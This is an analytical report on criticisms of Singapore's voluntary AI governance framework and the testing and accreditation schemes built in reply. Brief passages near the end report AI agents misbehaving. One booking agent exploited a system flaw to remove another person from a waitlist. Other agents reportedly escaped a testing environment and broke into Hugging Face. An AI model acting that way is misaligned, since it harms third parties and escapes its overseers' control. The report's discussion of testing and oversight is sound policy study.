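# Criticisms of Singapore's voluntary AI governance framework, led by Yeong Zee Kin, and the replies to them

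## The 2019 framework and Yeong's case for keeping it voluntary

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) provides voluntary guidelines for companies that use artificial intelligence. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the data protection regulator, published it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Critics have objected that companies assess themselves under it, that companies can use an ethics code as publicity, that the framework offers little on severe risks from the most capable models, and that nobody enforces it. Most of these objections stem from choices made at the start, and Yeong Zee Kin, the official who led the work, gave reasons for those choices.

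### Yeong and the agencies behind the framework

Yeong, a lawyer, had been a prosecutor, a partner in a private technology practice and chief information officer of the Supreme Court before he turned to AI policy. At the time of the second edition, he was both assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that develops Singapore's AI frameworks, and deputy commissioner of the PDPC. He was therefore encouraging industry to adopt AI while overseeing the enforcement of data protection law. The Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the PDPC. In a biographical note, the Singapore Academy of Law credits Yeong with having "spearheaded" the framework. He also sat on the expert group that drafted the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

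Yeong's departure from IMDA affects which of its policies he can be held responsible for. On 13 February 2023 the Singapore Academy of Law (2023), which promotes and develops the legal profession, announced that Yeong, then still at IMDA, would become its chief executive on 1 April. AI Verify, the testing toolkit launched in May 2022, therefore dates from his time at the agency, while IMDA's frameworks for generative and agentic AI came after he left. He was no longer a regulator when he returned to the subject in the *Straits Times* with *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation* (Yeong, 2024).

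### Soft law and what it recommends

Lawyers call guidance, codes and standards soft law when ignoring them carries no legal penalty. The Model Framework is soft law, and Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) notes that it "is not legally binding". In the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the regulator warned that adopting the guidelines does not excuse anyone from existing statutes or prove compliance with the rules of a regulated sector such as finance or healthcare. But a company that has documented its risks and decisions can use those records to show a regulator or an aggrieved customer that it made reasonable efforts.

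The framework has two high-level principles. Decisions that companies make with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that people's well-being and safety come first in design and use. PDPC conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible and asked companies to strive for them. It did not define what counts as fair. Companies write their own ethical principles and can borrow from a list of existing ones in an annex. In a later slide presentation, *Regulators' Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, Yeong listed as one of the framework's characteristics that it "does not define ethical standards".

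The practical advice falls into four areas.

- **Internal governance.** Someone in the company should be responsible for each stage of an AI system's use, with the board's support. The payments company Mastercard, one of PDPC's examples, sends high-risk projects to a council of senior staff and lets low-risk ones go ahead without review.
- **Human involvement.** The company decides how much control a person keeps over the system's decisions.
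- **Operations management.** This covers the data and the model. Companies should know where their data came from, test for bias and be able to explain results. Where they cannot explain a result, they can at least document that the system decides the same way when given the same facts.
- **Communication with stakeholders.** Companies should disclose that they use AI, take feedback, and consider letting people ask for a review of decisions that affected them.

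Some of the advice is concrete. In the bias example, the recruitment technology firm pymetrics applies a test from US employment law, under which the selection rate for any protected group must be at least 80 per cent of the majority group's rate. If a model picks 50 of 100 qualified men, it must pick at least 40 of 100 qualified women. PDPC envisaged outside audits of an algorithm only when a regulator asks for one or a supplier is helping a customer answer a regulator, and even then it advised weighing the expense against the benefit.

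The second edition, published in 2020, is longer and more detailed than the first, but its recommendations are worded less firmly. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) says companies "should" implement a sound system of risk management, while the 2020 edition says they "can consider" one. For safety-critical systems, the 2019 edition says companies "should ensure" that a person can assume control, and the 2020 edition says "it would be prudent" to do so. The published summary of changes lists the new examples and technical measures but not the weaker wording. The framework imposed no legal duties, so the new wording did not change any, but it did lower the standard against which a company would measure itself.

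PDPC also limited the guidelines to companies that deploy AI at scale, excluding those that merely install updated off-the-shelf software that contains AI. The guidelines do not cover legal liability, effects on employment, AI "falling into hands of wrong people", or catastrophic failure after a cyberattack on a company that depends heavily on AI.

### How much should a human be involved?

The framework's most developed method concerns human oversight, for which PDPC distinguishes three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the system only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human *over the loop*, a person supervises and can step in or adjust the settings, as a driver does when satellite navigation plans a route into heavy traffic. With a human *out of the loop*, the system decides and nobody can override it.

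To choose the level of human involvement, a company first sets its commercial goals for the system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs them against the risks in light of its corporate values. It then defines what harm would mean in its setting and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. These estimates place the decision in one of four boxes, from low on both to high on both. More serious harm calls for more human involvement. PDPC set no thresholds, reasoning that harm means different things in a hospital and in a clothing store.

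PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm is recommending a product the customer does not want. Its severity is low because the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability could be high or low depending on how good the system is, but the low severity is enough in either case to take the human out of the loop. The shop then reviews the arrangement regularly.

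A medical diagnosis tool would fall at the other end of the range, though PDPC did not work through that example. A missed disease or a wrong treatment can cause grave and irreversible harm, so even a tool that seldom errs stays in the high-severity row. The doctor makes the final decision, and the system has to show which factors it used and how much weight each carried so that the doctor can do more than sign off on its output.

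In the 2019 version of the shop example, PDPC also noted that the recommender might keep pushing sugary drinks at certain people and that, given concern about diabetes, the shop should consider tuning it to do so less. Each suggestion is trivial and the customer can refuse it, but the accumulated effect may damage someone's health, a harm the low-severity label misses. The 2020 edition omits this passage. Both editions acknowledge that some risks appear only across a group, as when many investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, but the four boxes rate the harm from a decision about one individual (or, since 2020, one organisation).

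The second edition added other considerations, including whether the harm is reversible and whether it is practicable to involve a person. Involving a person can be impracticable even when the potential harm is severe. PDPC's examples of impracticable cases were high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, and a driverless vehicle can kill someone. For safety-critical systems, PDPC said that a person should be able to take over or, failing that, the system should shut down safely.

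Both considerations led Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, to take humans out of the loop. It makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for humans to review, and a poor match between driver and passenger rarely endangers anyone. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory reporting software to financial institutions, kept a human in the loop because wrong output could cost its customers heavily.

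### The self-assessment guide and the company cases

PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) announced two companions to the second edition. One was the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), which the Singapore agencies wrote with the World Economic Forum and with contributions from over 60 organisations. The World Economic Forum published it as *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020).

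ISAGO is a long table with questions on the left and practices on the right. The questions start with why the company wants AI at all and then follow the four areas. Nearly all the practices begin with the word "consider". On human involvement, for instance, ISAGO advises keeping a person in the loop when human judgement would significantly improve the decision, as with bids for commodities worth millions. The company can take the person out when a model makes thousands or millions of tiny decisions. For cases in between, it can set a confidence level below which staff must check the result. The guide adds the company's appetite for risk, its customers' experience and its operating costs as factors. The first edition had no such list, and operating costs are a burden on the company, not a harm to the person the decision affects.

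The guide has no score or pass mark, and companies do not file their answers with anyone. It advises them against trying to implement every practice, and labels some questions "Relevant only in limited scenarios". Those include whether an independent team has tried to reproduce the model's results and whether the company keeps records that would let outsiders assess the system. Tan Kiat How, then IMDA's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that professionals could use the guide to assess a company's implementation, so companies could choose to ask for an outside assessment from the beginning.

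The other companion, PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, describes how eight organisations, including the banks DBS and HSBC, applied the framework. DBS's money-laundering surveillance system raised too many false alarms, so the bank trained a model on about 8,000 past alerts, tested it on roughly 4,500 others, and used it to estimate how likely each new alert was to be false. Staff did not review alerts that the model classed as false with high confidence, but did review those where confidence was low. DBS classed this as human-over-the-loop. PDPC's *Volume 2 Compendium of Use Cases* added more organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the Australian city of Darwin.

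The cases are good evidence that a company can put the framework into practice, but because PDPC chose them to encourage imitation, they are poor evidence of how many companies do so or whether the people affected fare better. PDPC told readers that responsible practice would let them "distinguish themselves from others", which is a commercial reason to adopt it. The group involved was also fairly small, since all eight companies in IMDA's *List of organizations featured in the Model Framework* are among those PDPC thanks in the second edition's acknowledgements for feedback on the text.

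### Yeong's reasons

Yeong set out his case in an interview with Angela Daly of the University of Strathclyde and Aishwarya Natarajan of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), a German political foundation. The published interview is undated but almost certainly took place in the first half of 2020, because Yeong referred to ISAGO, which came out that January, and described himself as a current observer on the European Commission's expert group on AI. That group finished its work in June 2020, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin*.

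Yeong first argued that industry had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to become established, so governance had to be "voluntary and light-touch for now". S Iswaran, the minister responsible, had argued much the same at Davos a year earlier. In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), he called AI "too new and too nascent" for very firm rules and described the collaboration with industry as a way to learn what might eventually become regulation.

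Yeong's next reason was that early regulation raises the cost of compliance, which discourages companies from trying unproven uses of AI. He did not estimate the size of this effect. He also held that public trust is key to the adoption of AI, which complicates his argument because a badly handled failure could put people off too. Early rules could slow adoption or speed it up, depending on how far voluntary promises earn that trust, and in 2020 nobody had enough evidence to tell which.

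Yeong's third argument was that rules should follow the effects of a technology on consumers and markets, and that ideally each sector should have its own. When the interviewers asked whether high-risk and low-risk AI are easy to tell apart, he thought it possible but did not want regulation to focus on the distinction. A model that recognises objects is harmless when it searches a shop's catalogue, but if the same model is used in a driverless car, the rules for such cars should apply, covering the brakes as well as the software. This is a strong argument against regulating "AI" as one thing, but it relies on each sector having a regulator prepared to act, and the example Yeong gave from finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness and accountability, was itself guidance.

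Yeong also wanted to try existing law first. Product liability and tort (the law of civil wrongs) might already determine who pays when an AI system causes damage, and data protection law already applied. Singapore had funded a research centre at Singapore Management University to study how far existing law could apply to AI. Where it fell short, Parliament could amend it, as it had amended the Road Traffic Act to allow trials of autonomous vehicles.

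The arguments about inexperience and the burden on untried uses weaken as companies gain practice. Yeong acknowledged this by saying "for now", though he named no date or test for when that period would end. Someone could still prefer sector rules and existing law however mature the technology became. Yeong also did not think self-assessment would be enough indefinitely. In the same interview, he said that Singapore was exploring a scheme, based on the Model Framework, to certify organisations with robust AI governance, and was working with a professional body on training and certification for the people who implement AI.

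## Companies judging themselves, and the testing tools built in reply, 2019 to 2026

The objection that companies assess themselves reached the PDPC about five months after the first edition came out. The PDPC had asked for feedback, and on 26 June 2019 it received a long reply from members of DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, along with AI researchers, data scientists and academics. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI (2019), in *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"*, supported the project and agreed that companies needed baseline guidance, but complained mainly that the PDPC had defined the guiding principles very briefly. It wanted each principle made "concrete, meaningful and measurable", partly so that the PDPC could collect sample data and decisions from companies and check them. Adoption would have stayed voluntary, but companies would no longer have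 been the only judges of how well they followed the framework.

The group also noted that the acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, although the minister's foreword mentioned academics among those consulted. It asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and suggested citizens' juries on the effects of AI.

The group argued that because testing for bias and explaining decisions take time and money, a company that expects its rivals to skip them has a reason to skip them too. It proposed that the PDPC convene meetings where companies could show one another that they were able and willing to follow the framework.

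The second edition, released seven months later, did not meet the central request. PDPC still did not define fairness or require companies to send it any data or decisions. The new edition also kept the exclusion for updated off-the-shelf software, though the working group had asked for guidance on checking such products before buying them. Companies did get more practical detail and ISAGO, the self-assessment guide. The published company cases came closest to the proposed meetings because they let firms show their practices, but PDPC chose the cases and no rival or outsider examined them.

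### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using ethical commitments to look responsible or to head off regulation without changing conduct. In an early account, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner warned that ethics was becoming a new name for industry self-regulation. He proposed ways to tell serious ethics codes from the rest, including outside participation, independent oversight, a stable and justified list of standards, and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law.

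The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which Yeong attended as an observer. Metzinger had worked on a list of uses that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he complained that industry representatives and others had pressed the group to drop the language of "red lines".

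Neither was writing about Singapore, so this is a general criticism applied to the Model Framework. The Framework meets Wagner's criteria only in part. PDPC said clearly that the guidelines do not displace existing law. But there was no independent oversight, and companies wrote their own ethical principles, which is hard to reconcile with a stable list of standards.

The published cases do not show whether any company used the framework as cover, because they lack evidence of how companies behaved before and after adopting it. Singapore's officials were open about putting off binding rules, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding it. The weakness is that an outsider could not tell a company that had changed its practices from one that had only written them up well.

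### How AI Verify works

The government responded with testing tools for companies. On 25 May 2022, Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, launched a pilot version of AI Verify at Davos. IMDA and the PDPC had developed AI Verify, which consists of a testing framework that sets out what to check and a software toolkit that runs the technical tests and records the results.

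The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes how a company checks a system for explainability. The company starts with a definition, roughly the ability to assess what led to a system's decision, and then addresses two criteria. The first is that it can run a method that shows what drives the model's output. For this it uses a tool such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input (an applicant's income, say) contributed to a result. The second is that it can show it preferred models that are easier to interpret. For this it produces documents recording its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. The software then compiles a report.

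The pilot version covered eight principles, but only explainability, robustness and fairness had technical tests. Robustness means that the model still performs as expected when given unexpected input. The company relied on documents alone for the other five principles, which were transparency, repeatability, safety, accountability and human oversight. The report on these five is a checklist of whether the specified documents exist, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a careless risk assessment could get the same tick as a thorough one.

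The framework listed three more principles that the pilot did not assess: security, data governance, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Yeong, Lee and Tan explained in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* that testing for the first two was already well developed internationally. The current version, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers all eleven principles. Since May 2025, companies have also been able to use it for generative AI. They support the process checks for each principle with documentary evidence.

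The Ministry of Communications and Information acknowledged in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. Companies run the tests themselves. They also "determine their own benchmarks", according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The pilot version had no pass marks because the technology and testing methods were changing so fast, but IMDA planned to add some as experience grew.

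Yeong and his co-authors called voluntary self-assessment "a start". The argument for in-house testing was that companies did not want to hand over their models and data. Yeong listed avoiding this as a feature of the toolkit in *Singapore's Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*, a slide presentation from his time at IMDA. He noted on the same slide that Singapore was working towards independent third-party testing.

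### Why the choice of measure matters

A company settles much of the fairness test before any software runs. It names the sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and the toolkit checks for bias only on those. If the company leaves out nationality, the toolkit will not check for bias by nationality. The company also picks the measure of fairness, with the help of a decision tree in the toolkit.

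Suppose a bank tests a lending model on two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first group 600 would repay, and in the second 450 would. The model approves 540 applicants in the first group who would repay and 60 who would default. In the second it approves 405 who would repay and 45 who would default.

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 45% |
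| Share of good payers approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 15% | 8% |

If the bank chooses the measure in either of the middle rows, it will find that the model treats the groups identically. If it compares approval rates instead, it will find that the second group's rate is 75 per cent of the first's, which would fail the 80 per cent test that pymetrics, the recruitment firm in PDPC's example, applied to hiring.

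The bank could pass that test by approving 30 more people in the second group. If all 30 were good payers, it would approve 97 per cent of good payers in that group and 90 per cent in the other. If all 30 were defaulters, the share of approved applicants who repay would fall to 84 per cent. Because the two groups repay at different rates, no lender could equalise all four rows except by refusing everyone.

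Each measure has reasonable arguments behind it, so the bank could choose any of them in good faith. Companies using AI Verify are asked for documents showing a strategy for choosing the measure. But the choice determines the result, and the company making it has an interest in that result. An outside tester could run the same software and get the same favourable result if the bank still chose the measure.

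### Bringing in outside testers

In June 2023, after Yeong's departure, IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation as a non-profit subsidiary to develop the tools with industry. The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. The rules required technical tests of the whole application by a tester from outside the organisation that built or used it. Checking documents or testing only the underlying model did not count.

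Changi General Hospital's case shows what an outside tester can add. The hospital was testing an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. At first, it compared the application's final output with an expert's answer. The testing firm Softserve added two intermediate checks: whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports, and whether its recommendation matched the one that standard medical guidelines would give on those facts. A wrong polyp count from a colonoscopy report can make an otherwise good summary useless, and a general score for summary quality may not reflect the error.

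The deployers still decided which risks mattered, and the testers examined a subset of those. Inaccuracy was the most common, at 15 of the 17 applications, compared with five for unfair bias. One of the five was MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, which was tested by comparing selection rates by sex and race, as in the first row of the loan table. Letting deployers choose makes sense because a hospital, for example, knows its own dangers better than a tester does. But it also means that testers examine a risk that falls mainly on outsiders only if the deployer cares about it.

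Most tests were small. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. If an application fails once in every 1,000 uses, 300 independent tests will miss the fault about 74 per cent of the time.

In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01 per cent failure rate with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That figure is far too low. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, and 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000.

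Finding suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality, privacy or security was an obstacle in five, so Yeong's point about commercial sensitivity was valid. But testers found solutions, including connecting to the application remotely and working in a separate test environment. By 2025 confidentiality was a weak reason to forgo outside testing, although it still called for careful arrangements.

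The foundation and IMDA wanted to learn how companies chose and ran tests, and the pilot is informative about that. They did not seek access to the test results, and the pilot cannot show how many applications failed or whether any deployer fixed the problems the tester found.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Under the terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay between the deployer and the tester, and go to a regulator only if one of them asks. A participant can choose not to involve a regulator. Each pair publishes a case study describing the risks, methods and difficulties, but not the results. Confidentiality probably draws in companies that would otherwise stay away, but their customers learn only that a test took place and how it was done.

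### A testing standard and accredited testers

Buyers cannot compare test reports if every tester uses its own method. On 20 April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government agency for business development, announced a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the standard would standardise two ways of testing generative AI: benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

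Work on the standard began before the announcement. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of September 2025. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists the document as an approved project with a working-group draft, so companies cannot yet cite it as a finished standard. The draft covers systems that take text and return text. AI agents, which can also use other software and act on a user's behalf, need further tests.

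IMDA published the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability in October 2026. Its four steps are to identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers check the outcome, and also which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have missed the removal.

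IMDA consulted government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The companies had relevant experience, but critics could repeat the 2019 complaint about who gets consulted.

On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The scheme addresses a problem that EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes as the lack of a clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Four of the firms had been testers in the 2025 pilot, and PwC Singapore belonged to a network that had been one, so all five had a track record, but the foundation was judging firms it already worked with. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief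 executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation covers specific competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, says applicants are assessed on technical skill, track record, finances, capacity and whether they can do what they advertise. Applicants pay no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. The listed criteria do not require testing firms to be independent of their clients, for example by limiting the other services they can sell them. The foundation warns that accreditation does not certify any AI system as safe and that the assessment does not cover later changes to a system. The buyer of the test remains responsible for accepting the risk.

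### Who has to test, and who pays

*An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) described Singapore's whole regime as advisory, and the schemes added since are also voluntary. A sector regulator can still demand tests under its own rules, but under IMDA's schemes a company can decline to test, or test and not disclose a bad result. The terms of the sandbox and the accreditation programme do not oblige it to fix what a tester finds.

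The deployer normally pays the tester. In the sandbox, it chooses the tester through commercial discussions, and IMDA and the foundation said in 2025 that they were working towards covering part of the fee. A tester that depends on the client for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do. Accreditation gives it a reason to be rigorous, because a firm has to renew it each year and would not want to lose it. The strength of that incentive depends on whether the foundation reviews the quality of a firm's past work at renewal, and it may see little of that work because results are confidential.

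The outside testers answer part of the original objection. A company that wants an independent view can now find a firm whose competence someone has checked, and a business customer can insist on seeing the report before it signs a contract. A person refused a loan by an AI system has no such leverage. The competitive problem from 2019 also remains, because careful companies pay for testing that careless ones skip.

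Singapore has also built only part of what it planned. The 2022 article on the OECD's site described future certification bodies that would approve testers' reports and certify companies' claims about their AI. The 2026 programme accredits the testers but does not provide for anyone to approve their reports.

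## Generative AI, severe risks and international work, 2023 to 2026

Yeong wanted rules to depend on how a technology is used, with separate sets for areas such as driverless cars and finance. This approach suits a company that uses a model for one known purpose better than it suits general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The same model can draft a letter, write software or help someone plan a fraud, and its developer cannot list the uses in advance.

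The Model Framework's text supports the objection that it offers little on severe risks. It addresses companies that deploy AI and excludes misuse and catastrophic failure after a cyberattack. Its method for weighing harm applies to particular decisions, so it does not cover a model that helps thousands of strangers do damage.

In May 2024, after Yeong had left IMDA, the agency and the AI Verify Foundation published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. It describes the 2019 and 2020 editions as groundwork for "traditional AI", meaning models that make predictions from historical data.

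### Misuse and superintelligence

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, wrote in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025) that debate about AI governance focuses on unintended harm from biased data and design, and that "too little attention" had gone to deliberate misuse and manipulation. He was describing the field as a whole, and presented this as a challenge that Singapore would have to meet.

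Harjani's main example was the adversarial attack, in which someone feeds a system input designed to fool it. The target might be a driverless car or a door that opens by face recognition. Such attacks are hard to detect, and he thought the defences were still immature. He suggested starting from a US government taxonomy of attacks and extending existing cybersecurity rules to AI.

Harjani also wrote that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and had kept to problems it could address with current technology. He left open whether that would be enough, but argued that countries have to prepare even while they disagree about the odds.

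An exchange in Parliament in February 2026 supports his argument. Darryl David, an MP, asked whether the government had studied the possibility of sentient AI arising in Singapore's networks. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), as the communications ministry is now called, replied that it had not, and that there was no evidence of sentience in today's systems. The ministry relied on cybersecurity controls, access restrictions, monitoring and human oversight. Sentience is a distraction, because a system can do damage without it, and those safeguards are sensible anyway. But the ministry did not explain how it would know when they were no longer enough.

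By September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was much blunter. IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that "loss of control is a very real risk" and that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you". He also warned that AI could help rogue actors develop biological or chemical weapons. Harjani's charge of avoidance was fair in 2025, but it no longer describes what ministers say in public.

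### Does an AI system ever have "full control"?

In *Mind the Gap*, a legal paper from March 2026, Osmond and Jego surveyed how eleven laws, guidelines and other texts define AI agents, and found fault with all of them. They criticised how the 2020 edition of Singapore's framework describes autonomy, objecting to its definition of human-out-of-the-loop, under which the AI system "has full control without the option of human override".

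Osmond and Jego point out that an agent is a language model inside a program that runs in a loop. The model produces text, which the program carries out as a command, perhaps by querying a database. The program then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next command. The system is autonomous when nobody has to confirm a command before the program executes it. What the agent can reach depends on the permissions, instructions and isolation that its developer chose. Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine those choices, and think that talk of the machine's "full control" distracts from them.

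This is a rather uncharitable reading of PDPC, which meant only that nobody can override the decision and left the choice of arrangement to the company. The paper also judges the 2020 text two months after IMDA published separate guidance on agents. Still, the criticism exposes a real weakness, because PDPC's three arrangements describe one decision at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. A person who approves the last step may not know what the agent accessed earlier.

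Osmond and Jego write that an agent's instructions, permissions and surrounding code strictly limit its behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that, contrary to its intentions, its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) recounts the episode and adds that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported break-ins by their own AI. Osmond and Jego could reply that the developers had built poor boundaries, but if the leading developers do this, a regulator also needs to know what a model can do once it is past them.

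### The generative AI framework

The 2024 framework has nine parts, which IMDA and the foundation call dimensions. Unlike the Model Framework, it has proposals for companies that train models and for governments, as well as for deployers.

| Dimension | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers, cloud providers and deployers share responsibility according to how much each controls |
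| Data | Policymakers clarify how privacy law applies to training data, and developers check data quality |
| Trusted development and deployment | Developers and deployers adopt common safety practices and disclose them in a standard form, like a food label |
| Incident reporting | Developers accept reports of flaws, and organisations report failures |
| Testing and assurance | Outside testers check systems against common standards |
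| Security | Developers protect models against attack |
| Content provenance | Developers and publishers help people recognise AI-generated content |
| Safety and alignment research | Governments and research institutes speed up and coordinate work on keeping models in line with human intentions |
| AI for public good | Governments and companies widen access, train workers and track energy use |

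IMDA and the foundation borrow their approach to incident reporting from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer, who typically has 90 days to fix the flaw and publish it. They say an organisation should also report actual failures, perhaps to the public and to governments, depending on the impact and on how far AI was involved. They note that "severe AI incident" needs a definition but do not give one. They cite the EU's AI Act, which gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report serious incidents such as a death. The 90-day routine works badly for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

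IMDA and the foundation acknowledge that current testing methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment and that tests for dangerous capabilities are lacking. They expected outside testers to begin with the same benchmarks that developers use, in which case outside tests would miss whatever the developers' own tests miss. They also hoped that accreditation would eventually ensure testers' independence as well as their competence, which the 2026 scheme only half achieves.

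The security proposals mostly concern attacks on the model. They include filters that catch malicious prompts and forensic tools that look for harmful code hidden inside a model. The proposals addressed part of Harjani's complaint, at least on paper, a year before he made it. They do less about misuse, since someone running an open-weight model can leave the filters off.

Severe risk appears by name in the research proposals, where IMDA and the foundation say they want people's ability to control generative AI to keep pace with "future catastrophic risks" as well as present ones such as bias. They recommend testing trained models for abilities such as copying themselves without help and planning over long periods, so that researchers can detect these abilities early. They also note that AI companies do most of the research on alignment (making models act as people intend), and they welcome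 the new public institutes.

The framework does not specify what should happen when a test finds a dangerous ability. IMDA and the foundation write that advanced models with implications for national security or society warrant more transparency to government, and that there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds" that would trigger extra oversight. They set no threshold themselves, and the text does not tell developers to stop training a model or withhold its release. The idea was available to them, since at a summit in Seoul that same month, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

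### The framework for agents

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced IMDA's framework for agentic AI at Davos in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps for organisations: assessing the risks and limiting the agent's powers, making people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and giving users the information and training to use agents responsibly. These steps include monitoring agents and requiring human approval for high-risk tasks.

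Limiting an agent's powers is close to what Osmond and Jego asked for. The framework mostly addresses ordinary business risks, such as the unauthorised payments and theft of personal data mentioned in The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). None of its four steps sets a level of danger above which a developer should hold back a model. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, but the Hugging Face break-in began inside a developer's own tests, before any customer was involved.

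IMDA is working with the Cyber Security Agency, the Government Technology Agency and companies such as Google to put the framework into practice and test agents in isolated environments. In October it added a starter kit for testing agents. In November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on further safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026).

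Ministers have not settled on how new the risks of AI agents are. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Teo as saying in July that the safety issues raised by agents are "honestly not completely well understood". In October Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state and former IMDA chief executive, called the risks "extensions of existing challenges". Both can be true, but poorly understood risks are a reason to restrict some uses until they can be tested properly, whereas Singapore can adapt its existing rules to risks that only extend familiar ones.

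### What the international work can do

Singapore has done much of its work on severe risks with other countries. In November 2023 it was one of 29 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional, and committed governments to cooperate on understanding the risk, but it did not bind any developer.

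In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The centre, at Nanyang Technological University, was set up in 2022 with S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. The institute does technical work, including joint tests with its counterparts abroad. In one test, reported in 2025, testers put more than 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that the strength of safeguards varied with the language. A developer that tests mainly in English could easily miss this. A later exercise examined whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity threats, mainly to learn how to run such tests. This work improves methods that everyone can use, but the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

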